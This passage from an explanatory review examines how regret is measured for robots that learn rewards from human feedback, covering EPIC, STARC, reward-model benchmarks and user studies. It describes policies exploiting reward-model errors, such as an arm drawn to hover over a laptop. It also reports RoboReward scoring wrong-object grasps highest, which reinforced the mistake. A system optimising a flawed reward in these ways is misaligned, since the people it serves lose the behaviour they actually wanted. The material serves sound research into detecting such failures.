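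Jeon and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designer wants it to move efficiently while keeping a suitable distance from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 candidate weight vectors and kept those that produced the right motion, and so had zero regret, in two training environments. In two further environments, the remaining candidates produced quite different motions, some of which brought the arm too close to the person. An improved trajectory and one more comparison were needed to narrow the candidates to those that gave the right result in all four environments.

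More training environments help only if they differ in the right way. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can choose in which of several environments an expert demonstrates a task. The environments share a reward but differ in where the robot starts or in how they respond to its actions. They show that the loss in any new environment is at most of the order of

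d⋆ d_U / (nm) + g⊥ B²

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The first term covers what the training environments can reveal. It shrinks as the total number of demonstrations grows, which is n rounds of m demonstrations each. The number d_U counts the independent directions of the weights that these environments reveal, and d⋆ is a similar count adjusted for noise. The second term covers everything else. B is the greatest length the true weight vector could have, and g⊥ measures how strongly the best behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no training environment reveals. Demonstrations don't appear in that term, so no number of them will reduce it.

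Villin and colleagues tested this in small random environments with 20 states. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss across 1,000 environments that the learner had never seen. Their loss differs slightly from ordinary regret because the score includes a bonus for varied behaviour.

| Where the expert demonstrated | Evenly diverse training set | Unevenly diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
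| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| All ten environments in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| The most informative environment each time | 0.029 | 0.126 |

Selecting environments added little when the ten were all about equally different from each other, since using all of them already removed most of the loss. Selection made a large difference when some environments were near-duplicates, since cycling through all ten wasted demonstrations. An environment can be the most informative even when the task is impossible there. In a set of random mazes, the learner often chose mazes whose goals were all walled off. The expert's aimless wandering there showed that no ordinary square was worth more than any other.

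### Averages and worst cases

A study that tests several instances has to combine the results. The two obvious ways are to report the average regret or the largest regret, and these can differ greatly for the same robot.

Suppose the robot always chooses between P, with features (0, 10), and Q, with features (q, 0), where q varies evenly between 0 and 20 across tasks. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the robot's estimate is (0.6, 0.4). The person prefers Q when q is above 10, but the robot chooses Q whenever q is above 6.67, so it makes a mistake in one task in six. Its average regret is only 0.14, but in the worst tasks, where q is just above 6.67, its regret is 1.67, a third of the ideal score. If q ranged up to 100 instead, the worst-case regret would stay the same, but the average would fall to 0.03 even though the robot hadn't improved. The average would fall because Q is so much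 better than P in most of the added tasks that even a poor estimate would usually lead to the right choice.

In the vehicle example, average and maximum regret rank the two estimates the same way. Over the two goals, the estimate that overrates jerk has an average regret of 0.125 and a maximum of 0.17, while the one that overrates length has an average of 0.26 and a maximum of 0.52. Two goals provide only weak evidence, though stronger evidence than either goal alone.

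Jeon and colleagues report both maximum and average regret in an experiment with eight gridworlds, four for training and four held out for testing. Each gridworld has ten pairs of start and goal, which makes 40 test instances. For each instance, they calculate the regret of the trajectory planned for every weight vector that still fits the feedback. Maximum regret is the largest of these values across all instances, and average regret is their mean. A robot that could ask for both demonstrations and comparisons ended with a lower maximum and a lower average than one that could ask only for demonstrations, and it needed fewer questions than one that used only comparisons. A high maximum could result from a difficult test instance or a bad candidate weight vector, and we can't tell which from the value alone. The robot also might never have acted on that candidate.

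Larian and colleagues report only the average regret over ten held-out layouts out of 50. In their gridworld, this average was exactly zero for a teacher that chose the training layouts carefully. Regret can't be negative, so the maximum was zero too. A teacher that spread the same number of questions at random left substantial regret, even though it used slightly more layouts. The conditions were favourable, because the careful teacher knew the true weights and never made a mistake, and the test layouts came from the same source as the training layouts.

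Average regret suits a robot that will do many small jobs whose losses can offset each other, provided the test instances occur about as often in the study as they will in use. It is a poor summary if a single bad motion could hurt someone. Villin and colleagues define how well a reward transfers by the worst case.

### Choosing the test instances

The simplest precaution is to test on instances not used in training. This is routine in machine learning, and Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend it for regret. But even a new instance may fail to show whether the robot has learned the person's preferences. In one of the experiments by Villin and colleagues, all the training environments gave the same information about the reward, and every method did about equally well on them, including methods that only copied the expert. The Driver instances in which nearly every estimate was close to ideal have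 the same defect. Even there, a poor estimate could still lead to regret for one of the five users, so an instance can be too easy for some people and hard enough for others. A simple check is to calculate the regret of random weights in each test instance. If random weights also have low regret, then low regret in that instance is not evidence of learning.

Random test instances can miss rare failures. In the example with P and Q, five tasks drawn at random would all avoid the troublesome range about 40% of the time, and the robot would appear perfect. With a simulated user, the experimenter can instead search for the value of q that produces the most regret. Wilde and Alonso-Mora propose this adversarial selection as future work, since it could yield a limit on the regret in any test instance and so soften their theorem. In the example, the search would end just above q = 6.67 and show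 that regret cannot exceed 1.67 in any task of this type.

The reliability of such a limit depends on how thorough the search is and which tasks it covers. A search that stops early can miss the worst task. A search that allows any features will find something like the example of cancelling features, where the loss is 99% but a real robot may never face the choice. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which tasks the robot could plausibly meet, and that decision affects the result as much as the learning method does.

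*Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (2026) uses the same kind of search both to test a model of behaviour and to improve it. The procedure selects the task on which the current model does worst compared with a reference policy, collects data there, refits the model to all the data so far and repeats. Applying this to a robot's weights would turn each failure into a training instance. Final regret would then have to be measured on other instances, because the robot would already have learned from the ones that exposed its mistakes.

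Outside an experiment, it may be impossible to choose which tasks the robot faces. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a robot that must take tasks in whatever order they arrive, with a person who evaluates its plans and provides demonstrations. In this setting, the robot is not generally guaranteed to ever identify the true weights. The total number of mistakes is still limited, because the robot learns something from each unfamiliar task it fails. If similar tasks keep arriving, it learns little new and mostly behaves well, so a long run of low regret may mean only that the tasks were alike.

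## How is regret used when the learned reward has no meaningful weights?

Many recent robots learn their reward as a neural network, which takes in camera images or the robot's state and returns a score. The network has no weights that a person would recognise as their priorities. Regret still works because it needs only the score of the robot's behaviour and the best possible score.

### From one trajectory to a policy

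A planned trajectory fixes the whole motion in advance. A policy, written π, picks an action in every state, so the robot can react if the cup slips or the person leans forward. The same policy can produce many trajectories, depending on where the robot starts and what happens by chance. Researchers therefore score a policy by its expected return, J(π), which is the total reward averaged over those trajectories. Policy regret is then

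policy regret = J(best policy) − J(learned policy)

with both returns computed under the true reward. Brown and Niekum's policy loss is the same quantity. If the robot always starts in the same place and nothing happens by chance, each policy produces a single trajectory and we are back to the regret of the earlier sections.

As with trajectories, we can normalise this by the range from best to worst:

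normalised policy regret = [J(best policy) − J(learned policy)] / [J(best policy) − J(worst policy)]

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prefer the normalised version.

Suppose that at each step a robot arm can work on the outer side of a table, in the gap beside a person, or in the space over a laptop. The person's true rewards per step for these areas are 0.9, 0.8 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in one area forever earns ten times its reward per step, so the three returns are 9, 8 and 0. A policy that always works beside the person has a regret of 1 and a normalised regret of 0.11.

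### What replaces weight error

Mehta and Losey also use θ in their neural reward model, but there it stands for the network's parameters. Comparing these parameters does not show how similar two sets of preferences are. For example, a very small network might multiply its input by b, replace any negative result with zero, and then multiply by a. With a = 6 and b = 1, it gives the same reward for every input as with a = 1 and b = 6, yet the cosine alignment between the two sets of parameters is only 0.32.

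Comparing individual rewards is not much better than comparing weights. Rescaling causes the same problem, and Skalse and colleagues point out that two reward functions with very small values can be close together yet favour opposite policies. Designers can also use potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the robot enters a state and subtracts it when the robot leaves. This changes most of the individual rewards but not the best policy.

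Researchers often measure prediction error, the average difference between predicted and true rewards on data held out from training. If they have only people's choices, they measure ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model puts in the right order. They can also calculate a distance between two reward functions after removing differences that don't affect behaviour.

### How a small error can produce a large regret

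A reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with a large regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this an error-regret mismatch. It proves that a low enough expected test error guarantees a low worst-case regret, but that for any fixed test error, however small, some realistic data distributions still allow a large regret. The main cause is that the optimised policy visits different states from those in the data.

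The table shows three invented reward models for the arm with three areas. People who demonstrate the task mostly avoid the laptop, so only 0.5% of the training data comes from that area.

| | Outer side | Beside the person | Over the laptop | Mean error on the data | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 60% | 39.5% | 0.5% | | |
| True reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | | |
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 1 |
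| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 |

Model 1 has by far the lowest error but leads to the worst possible policy. It is wrong only about the laptop, but a policy trained on it spends all its time there. The model's average error is 0.005 on the training data and 1.0 on the states the policy visits. Its ranking accuracy looks just as good, since it correctly orders 98% of possible pairs from different areas in the data. Model 2 has forty times the error of Model 1, but it underrates every area equally, so the arm behaves ideally.

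In this example, a short argument shows how both of the paper's results can be true. The arm chooses the wrong area only if the model underrates the best area, overrates the chosen one, or both. The loss per step can't exceed those two errors added together. If p is the share of the data from the least-visited area, each error counts in the mean with a weight of at least p, and therefore

loss per step ≤ mean error / p

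For Model 1 this limit is 0.005/0.005 = 1, which doesn't rule out any policy. If at least 20% of the data came from each area, a mean error of 0.005 would limit the loss to 0.025 per step. The arm would then have to choose the outer side, because even the second-best area loses 0.1. So for a given data set that covers every area, a low enough error guarantees a good policy. But however low the error is, some possible data set covers an area too thinly for that guarantee to hold. With a mean error of 0.0005, the same failure is possible if 0.05% of the data comes from above the laptop.

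A common precaution is to penalise the policy for departing from the behaviour in the data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that similar problems persist with such penalties. In the example, the standard penalty leads the arm to choose each area with a probability proportional to

share of the data × exp(estimated reward / τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. With Model 1 and τ = 0.1, the arm spends 1.8% of its time over the laptop, which may be acceptable. With τ = 0.02, it spends 55% of its time there. And if the model gave the laptop area a reward of 2 instead of 1, its mean error would still be only 0.01, but even the stronger penalty would leave the arm over the laptop more than 99% of the time.

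*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes another precaution, training several reward models and subtracting a penalty wherever the estimate is uncertain. If the models' estimates for the laptop area averaged 1.0 with a spread of 0.5, subtracting the spread would send the arm back to the outer side. The penalty fails if all the models make the same mistake. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved language models' results on summarisation and chat. But the method can only reweight existing examples, so it would be little help in an area with no data.

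### EPIC and its limit on regret

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is the distance between reward functions proposed in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. The calculation has three steps:

1. Adjust both reward functions so that any potential shaping cancels out.
2. Take a sample of the robot's possible moves, called the coverage distribution, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards on that sample.
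3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that

policy regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function and γ is the discount factor. K is a number large enough that no move is more than K times as frequent under either reward's best policy as it is in the coverage distribution. If the sample barely covers a move that one of the policies relies on, K is huge and the limit is useless. Even with uniform coverage, K can be as high as 400 in a problem with ten states and four actions. With γ = 0.9, the EPIC distance is then multiplied by 64,000 times the size of the reward.

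This upper limit on regret holds even if the robot's moves have different effects in a new environment. No distance could provide a matching lower limit for every environment, because if the robot's actions made no difference to what happened next, every policy would have zero regret, however wrong the learned reward was.

The paper tests EPIC in a simulated maze, where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. One reward function, Mirage, matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table compares three faulty or learned rewards with the true one, using three coverage distributions.

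| Reward used to train the policy | EPIC distance, random moves | EPIC distance, expert's moves | EPIC distance, mixture | True return of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations (state-only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

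Random movement rarely reaches the false goal, and an expert has no reason to go near it. With either kind of coverage alone, Mirage looks better than the reward learned from comparisons, although the policy trained on Mirage ends up about 25 points below the one trained on the true reward. Mixing the two exposes the fault because the expert's moves take the point around the wall and the random moves then take it off the direct path.

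The policy trained alongside the reward learned from demonstrations performed well, earning −5.43, but a new policy trained from scratch on that reward earned only −27.3. So one robot's good behaviour does not establish that its learned reward would be safe to give to another. The figures also depend on how well training works. In a second maze with the wall moved, the policy trained on the reward learned from comparisons earned −5.04, while the one trained on the true reward earned only −6.59, so regret measured against the latter would be negative.

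### STARC and limits in both directions

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's limit on regret scales with the size of the reward function, ‖R‖. That size can be very large, for instance because of shaping bonuses that cancel out, even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same return. A regret that is small relative to ‖R‖ could then be almost all the return the robot had to gain. They show that EPIC provides no general limit on normalised regret.

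Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), removes shaping and one further difference. If an action has several possible outcomes, moving reward from one outcome to another without changing the average has no effect on which policy is best. STARC then divides each reward function by its size and measures how far apart the results are. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues prove that

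L × distance ≤ worst-case normalised regret ≤ U × distance

where L and U are positive constants. The worst case covers every pair of policies, not only the best ones. It is the most that the person could lose when the robot switches from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for this regret to be low. Geometrically, the distance reflects the angle between two reward functions, much like the earlier limit for linear weights.

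A common form of STARC runs from 0 to 2. In the three-area example, Model 2 is at distance 0 from the true reward and Model 1 is at 1.90, so STARC reveals the fault that the average error hid. Model 3 is at 1.62 even though its policy is ideal. It ranks the best area first but ranks the laptop above the space beside the person, which would matter if something blocked the outer side. Two unrelated reward functions would be 1.41 apart. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the scale and places unrelated reward functions near 0.5, although half of 1.41 is 0.71.

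In simulations with 32 states, four actions and 49,152 pairs of reward functions, STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with the regret of the best policies, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The result depends on how size and distance are measured, and one variant of EPIC had a correlation of only 0.05. In a simulated reaching task with continuous motion, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. Their estimate for two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0, was 0.90, probably because sampling noise adds up instead of cancelling. The estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order, so they were useful for comparing rewards but not as absolute distances.

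Unlike EPIC, STARC depends on how the environment responds to the robot, so each result applies to only one environment. Both distances need the true reward or a good stand-in for it.

### How researchers judge current robot reward models

Current reward models for real robots mostly take a video and an instruction, such as "put the marker in the holder", and estimate how far the robot has got. There is no true reward for such a video. *Position* (2026), which argues that these models need examples of bad behaviour, names this as a main obstacle to evaluating them. It combines people's pairwise comparisons of robot attempts into a ranking for each task, then checks how often a model's total reward disagrees with that ranking.

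Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a model of this kind on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. They tested it on 976 new trajectories from three institutions, using several measures:

- Value order correlation checks whether predicted progress rises steadily during a successful attempt.
- Kendall's τ checks whether the final rewards put failed, suboptimal and successful attempts in the right order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one.
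- The success-failure gap is the average difference in final reward between successful and failed attempts.

The first two can give very different impressions of the same model, as Liang and colleagues found when they removed parts of the training.

| Training | Value order correlation | Kendall's τ | Success-failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful attempts only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
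| With comparisons between attempts added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With failed attempts added as well | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation hardly changes, because it uses only successful videos and treats elapsed time as the correct answer. A model could score well by learning that videos of robots tend to end in success. *SARM2* (2026) also measures errors in predicted progress on held-out demonstrations, but adds a separate test on robots' own attempts, including failures.

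Rankings and absolute scores can also favour different models. *FLORA* (2026) compares models' scores with human grades on RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 episodes graded from 1 to 5. Its own reward model was off by 0.40 points on average, compared with 0.55 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. But Astra scored higher at ranking trajectories from unfamiliar settings, with 82.3 against 72.0. Neither result shows which model would produce a robot with lower regret. *FLORA* also notes that public benchmarks do not test whether a model can find the moments when a robot acts badly.

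If there are no ties, a Kendall's τ of 0.64 means that the model ranks 82% of pairs correctly. On the same test set, *Grana* (2026) reports 0.69, averaged over six groups of trajectories. These figures count every wrongly ranked pair equally, whether the person would barely notice the difference or would lose a laptop. They also cover only the recorded attempts, whereas a robot that optimises the reward will produce new ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a model that ranks perfectly leads to slow learning if it gives nearly the same reward to everything the initial policy does.

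Experiments with language models suggest that the usefulness of a reward model's accuracy depends on which examples it is measured on. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a general benchmark was negatively correlated with the gain in true reward after training, and choosing a reward model by this accuracy led to high regret. Accuracy on examples close to those used in training was a much better guide.

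*RoboReward* (2026), which introduced RoboRewardBench and compared 22 models on it, is more optimistic about robots and treats progress on the benchmark as a meaningful proxy for usefulness. Liang and colleagues used rewards from the RoboReward model to train a real robot arm, and its success rate on one task rose from 20% to 55%. With their own model, it reached 85%. They found that RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

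Success rates are closer to regret than rankings are, because they measure what the trained robot achieves. If the person cared only about success, a robot that succeeded 85% of the time would have a regret of at most 15 percentage points. But the 85% figure comes from only 20 trials, and 17 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%.

Regret can be measured better in simulation, where a program can detect success and supply a true reward for it. Liang and colleagues picked two simulated tasks in which training on the success signal alone eventually reaches nearly 100% success. With their model's learned reward, the policy reached that level with a quarter to half as much practice. Once both policies succeed almost every time, their final regret is nearly the same, so the benefit of the learned reward is lower cumulative regret during training.

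This regret measures only whether the robot completes the task. The robot gets the same success label whether it carries the cup around the laptop or over it, so two robots with equal success rates can have very different regrets under the preferences of a person who cares about the route. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of these models, similarly cautions that better policy performance does not by itself show that a reward measures progress faithfully.

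## Whose preferences count as true in a study with people?

Calculating regret requires the person's true weights, which no participant can write down. The appendix to *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* therefore rules out both cosine alignment and relative reward for user studies. Several studies with people still report regret, because the experimenters chose the "true" weights themselves. Others don't calculate regret and instead ask participants what they think of the result.

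### Simulated users

The easiest way to know the true weights is to use simulated users. Habibian and colleagues used their formula, given earlier, to calculate belief-averaged regret for 100 simulated users with random weights, who each answered 20 questions. These users followed a version of the noisy-choice formula with a third possible answer, "I don't know", which they gave 46% of the time when two motions had equal scores. In the researchers' online study, 50 people watched a robot's questions and rated how sure it seemed to be about each preference. They judged this correctly, but they taught the robot nothing, so there was no regret to measure.

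Simulated users let an experimenter test many preferences against an exact standard, but they make only the mistakes that someone programmed. Some papers test the same method on both simulated users and people, and the results don't always match.

In the simulation by Losey and colleagues described earlier, updating one weight at a time instead of all at once cut the user's correcting time by about a third. When 12 people tried the same two update rules, interaction time and force did not differ significantly. The tasks weren't identical, but the simulated user's habit of pulling the cup towards its body also made updating all the weights at once look bad.

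In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, users answer with a slider that runs from −1 to 1. The simulated answers had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. After pilot trials with real people, the researchers raised this to 0.35, and they acknowledge that such a high figure suggests their model of people may be inaccurate.

*CRED* compares its own way of generating questions with one that shows random motions in random surroundings. In a simulated delivery task, *CRED*'s method beat every rival that used random surroundings except this one. In a study with 25 people, the median correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.78 for *CRED*'s method and 0.57 for the random one. People found the random motions harder to interpret, while a simulated user doesn't have that difficulty because it reads the features directly. The study with people stopped after six questions,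 which may partly explain the reversal.

Success with simulated users therefore shows that a method works if people behave like the program that simulates them. It is good evidence about the learning algorithm, but weak evidence about anything that depends on how people look at motions or make mistakes.

### Assigned objectives

Experimenters can assign an objective by choosing the true weights and asking participants to teach them to the robot. Losey and colleagues explain that they did this because participants might have different preferences, which the researchers could not observe directly.

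The experimenters still have to communicate the objective. Losey and colleagues demonstrated the desired motion, *CRED* used verbal instructions, and Mirenzi and Admoni showed a picture of the finished arrangement. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) told 12 people that a robot should keep a mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person, and also showed them three motions that scored highly under the true weights.

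None of these methods conveys the weights themselves. In the three-trajectory task from earlier sections, suppose an experimenter shows participants trajectory B and asks them to teach it. B is ideal for any first weight between 0.375 and 0.625, so participants know what the robot should do but not how bad the alternatives are. If the robot chooses trajectory A, its regret is 0.2 at one end of that range and 0 at the other. Reproducing B gives zero regret anywhere in the range, but the regret of any other trajectory depends on the exact first weight, which participants never saw.

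Verbal instructions can be even less precise. In *CRED*'s delivery task, the researchers asked people to avoid asphalt roads and mentioned that grass might be less energy-efficient. They scored the results with weights of −5 per unit of asphalt, −2 per unit of grass, −0.1 per unit of paving or concrete, and −1 per unit of path length. Suppose one route has nine units of paving and one of asphalt, and another has 16 units of paving. The first scores −15.9 and the second −17.6. A participant who avoided asphalt however long the detour would choose the second route, and the scoring would treat this as a mistake. The paper suggests that a few poor results in its tabletop task may come from participants not following instructions, but those participants could also have understood the instructions differently.

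One participant in the study by Merker and colleagues was unsure how much priority to give one feature over the others. The experimenters had assigned each feature an exact weight, but the instructions didn't include these weights.

Assigned objectives do make learning methods easier to compare. All participants teach the same thing, so one method can't do better just because its users had simpler preferences. Mehta and Losey had 15 people teach a robot arm with four methods. Five people taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep away from the user, and five to scoop and pour. Participants marked the goal position themselves, but the experimenters decided how the arm should get there and calculated regret by that standard.

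Mehta and Losey's own method had the lowest average regret in all three tasks. Its advantage over behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions without learning a reward, was significant only in the task of keeping away from the user. Participants also rated it better than all three alternatives at learning the task. They wanted to use it again, but this is harder to interpret because two of the alternatives took over 15 minutes from teaching to finished motion, while this method took about ten.

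### Two studies of physical corrections

In the first study by Losey and colleagues, ten people corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and took it over a laptop in the third. Before each task, the experimenters showed participants the faulty motion and the desired one, then asked them to bring about the desired motion with as little interaction as possible.

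One version of the robot learned from each push and replanned the rest of its motion. The other used impedance control, which lets the arm give way when someone pushes it and then return to its original path. Participants attempted every task twice with each version. They used significantly less force with the learning robot and spent less time correcting it, and its task cost was lower.

Task cost was narrower than regret, though. Losey and colleagues measured only how far the feature that needed correcting was from its value on the ideal trajectory. The reward also included path length, which didn't affect the cost. In the laptop task, suppose the ideal path and the robot's path both avoid the laptop, but the ideal path has a length of 0.7 and the robot's has a length of 1.0. The cost is zero, but with a weight of −1 on length the regret is 0.3. The study therefore shows that participants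 corrected the intended fault, but not whether they made the rest of the motion worse.

Participants clearly preferred the learning robot on most questions. On a seven-point scale, it scored 5.1 for understanding, compared with 1.7 for the impedance robot, and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.8. Participants didn't rate it as more predictable. Some of the difference in understanding was inevitable, because one question asked whether the robot learned from corrections and the impedance robot couldn't learn. Participants also judged whether the robot understood "how I wanted it to do the task", although the experimenters had decided how it should do the task.

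The second study compared two rules, one that updates all the weights after a push and one that updates only one weight. Twelve people corrected the cup's height in one task, and both its height and its angle in another. The table shows how the one-weight rule compared with the all-weights rule.

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
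| Final regret | No improvement | Lower |
| Final error in cup angle | Lower | Lower |
| Final error in cup height | Higher | Lower |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

In the simpler task, updating one weight at a time protected the angle, which was already right, but made it harder to correct the height, possibly because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot updated the wrong weight. Losey and colleagues expect most real tasks to require several corrections, which would favour updating one weight at a time, but their study included only one such task.

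Averaged over both tasks, the two update rules did about equally well on executed regret, the loss on the path the arm physically took, with no significant main effect. The interaction was significant, meaning that the effect of the rule depended on the task. A participant could have ended up with a better-taught robot without seeing it move noticeably better.

The ratings fit that explanation. Participants thought the robot updating one weight at a time interpreted their corrections better and left them with fewer mistakes to undo, and it did make fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks. But they didn't feel significantly more successful at teaching the task, which agrees with the similar executed regret. The ratings may also reflect participants' expectations, because the experimenters had told them which update rule the robot was using and how it worked.

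### When alignment improves more than regret

Mirenzi and Admoni's study was much larger, with 101 online participants. The participants taught the robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, alternating with the artificial teacher two rounds at a time for 16 rounds. A screen hid the artificial teacher's lessons, so participants risked teaching things the robot already knew.

The robot showed participants a tailored pair of arrangements, a pair that summarised its average belief, or nothing, depending on the condition. The table gives the advantage of the tailored pairs as an effect size, which is the average difference within participants divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

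| Tailored pairs compared with | Final alignment | Regret removed in the participant's own rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.30 (p = 0.006) | 0.24 (p = 0.038) |
| Summaries of the average belief | 0.24 (p = 0.018) | 0.07 (p = 0.476) |

All of these effects are small. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 means that about 59% of people did better with tailored pairs than with summaries, and an effect of 0.07 means about 53%.

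Final alignment reflects all 16 rounds of teaching, but the regret measure covers only the participant's eight. Suppose regret starts at 1.0 in both conditions and the participant removes 0.3 in each. If the artificial teacher removes 0.5 with tailored pairs and 0.4 with summaries, final regret is 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, even though the participants contributed equally. It would be fairer to compare final alignment with final regret, or the regret measure with the alignment gained in the participant's own rounds.

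The difference between the two effects is also uncertain, even though only one is statistically significant. With 101 people, each has a margin of error of about 0.2, so 0.24 and 0.07 are compatible with the same underlying effect.

The picture of the correct arrangement creates a further difference between the measures. Mirenzi and Admoni say that participants knew the true weights because they could see the goal. The reward for an object placed x to the right of the plate and z behind it is

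w₁x + w₂z − w₃(x² + z²)

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the object's three weights. If w₃ is positive, the best position is x = w₁/(2w₃) and z = w₂/(2w₃). Doubling all three weights for the fork makes it count twice as much relative to the cup, but doesn't change where it should go. With nine weights and a fixed overall length, there are eight numbers to learn. The picture determines six of them, two for each object. The other two describe how much the objects matter relative to each other, which nobody can read from the picture. If the objects can be placed independently, errors in those two numbers lower alignment but cause no regret.

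### Weights fitted to the participant's own answers

If participants teach the robot their own preferences, an experimenter could estimate their weights from their answers and use the estimate as θ*. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), whose method learns from people's rankings of robot behaviours, describes a user's reward function as something that can't be observed directly but can be inferred through interaction. However, the robot makes the same inference, so the experimenter may end up comparing the robot's estimate with itself.

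Suppose a robot asks ten questions, and the experimenter treats the weights fitted to all ten answers as true. Regret might be high after three questions and low after nine. After ten it has to be zero, because the robot's estimate and the "true" weights are identical, and this would hold even if the participant had tossed a coin for every answer. Regret measured this way is useful for showing that the estimate has settled, but it doesn't show whether the person likes the motion.

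Pooling answers from two competing methods doesn't fully solve the problem. The method that produced the stronger evidence has more influence on the pooled weights, so its estimate is likely to be closer to those weights even if that evidence is misleading.

A better approach is to fit the reference weights to a separate set of questions that neither robot used. An accidental slip in one set then doesn't affect the other, but a consistent misunderstanding or a wrong assumption about how people answer affects both. In the three-trajectory task, if someone with true weights of (0.5, 0.5) answers both sets as if the weights were (0.7, 0.3), the robot plans A and has a measured regret of zero, although the person loses 0.1.

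Errors in the reference can also make a good robot score badly. If the separate answers were misleading but the robot had learned the true weights, it would correctly plan B. Measured against the reference weights (0.7, 0.3), B would still have a regret of 0.06. A small set of reference answers can therefore produce regret even when the robot has made no error.

### Measures that need no true weights

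An experimenter can check whether the robot predicts a person's separate answers, instead of converting those answers into reference weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* does this in two studies, with 18 and 14 people, who taught a robot to serve a drink the way they preferred. They could choose from three drinks, and they also considered the path's height and speed, the orientation of a pan, and whether the drink passed over or behind the pan. Before teaching, they wrote down their preferences on each factor to help them answer consistently.

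Participants answered ten questions for each learning method and another ten random questions for testing. The researchers calculated the log-likelihood of the test answers, which is the logarithm of the probability the robot's belief gave them. Slider answers led to significantly better predictions than answers of "A", "B" or "about equal". Informative questions led to better predictions than random ones.

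The slider had 21 positions, so guessing evenly among them would give a log-likelihood of about −30 over ten answers. A robot that gave every correct position a probability of 0.2 would score about −16, which is clearly better but doesn't show whether it would deliver the drink the right way. According to the paper, noisy answers can also raise the log-likelihood, because wrong predictions lower it only a little when the model allows for large errors. The main test used slider answers, the same format as one of the methods it compared, but the appendix includes a second test with both formats.

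Participants also watched the highest-scoring of 120 motions under each learned reward and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. The slider had no significant advantage in these ratings. It did slightly worse than the simpler answers with random questions and slightly better with informative ones. Informative questions seemed to lead to better final motions than random questions, with a p-value of about 0.05.

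The slider helped the robot predict answers but didn't clearly improve the motion it chose. Both can be true because the random test questions covered motions the robot would never choose, while the rating covered only its first choice. In the paper's driving simulation with informative questions, the simpler answers already earned 97% of the ideal reward, which left little room for improvement. The serving task may have been similarly easy.

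A rating is closer to what regret measures, but no particular score always means zero regret. Someone may give a motion 4 out of 5 because it is slightly worse than their ideal, or because they never give a 5. Someone else may give a motion a 5 because they haven't seen a better one. Comparing ratings from the same person helps with the reluctance to give a 5, but not with the failure to imagine a better motion.

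A direct choice between two final motions has a clearer connection to regret. If M₁ and M₂ are the motions from two methods in the same task, then

regret of M₂ − regret of M₁ = θ* · Φ(M₁) − θ* · Φ(M₂)

The ideal score cancels out when the two regrets are compared, so nobody needs to know the person's weights or find the ideal trajectory. If the person prefers M₁, and their choice reflects their true weights, then M₁ has lower regret. Repeating the comparison with the order hidden would reduce the effect of slips and expectations. The choice doesn't show how large either regret is, though, and both motions could be poor.

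*Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024) uses direct comparisons to check a single learned motion. After the robot has learned a person's preferred handshake, the person compares it with versions that have one parameter set higher or lower. If they prefer an altered version, the learned handshake can't be ideal. But it may not be the best available even if they reject every altered version, because someone might like a handshake that is both firmer and faster yet dislike either change alone.

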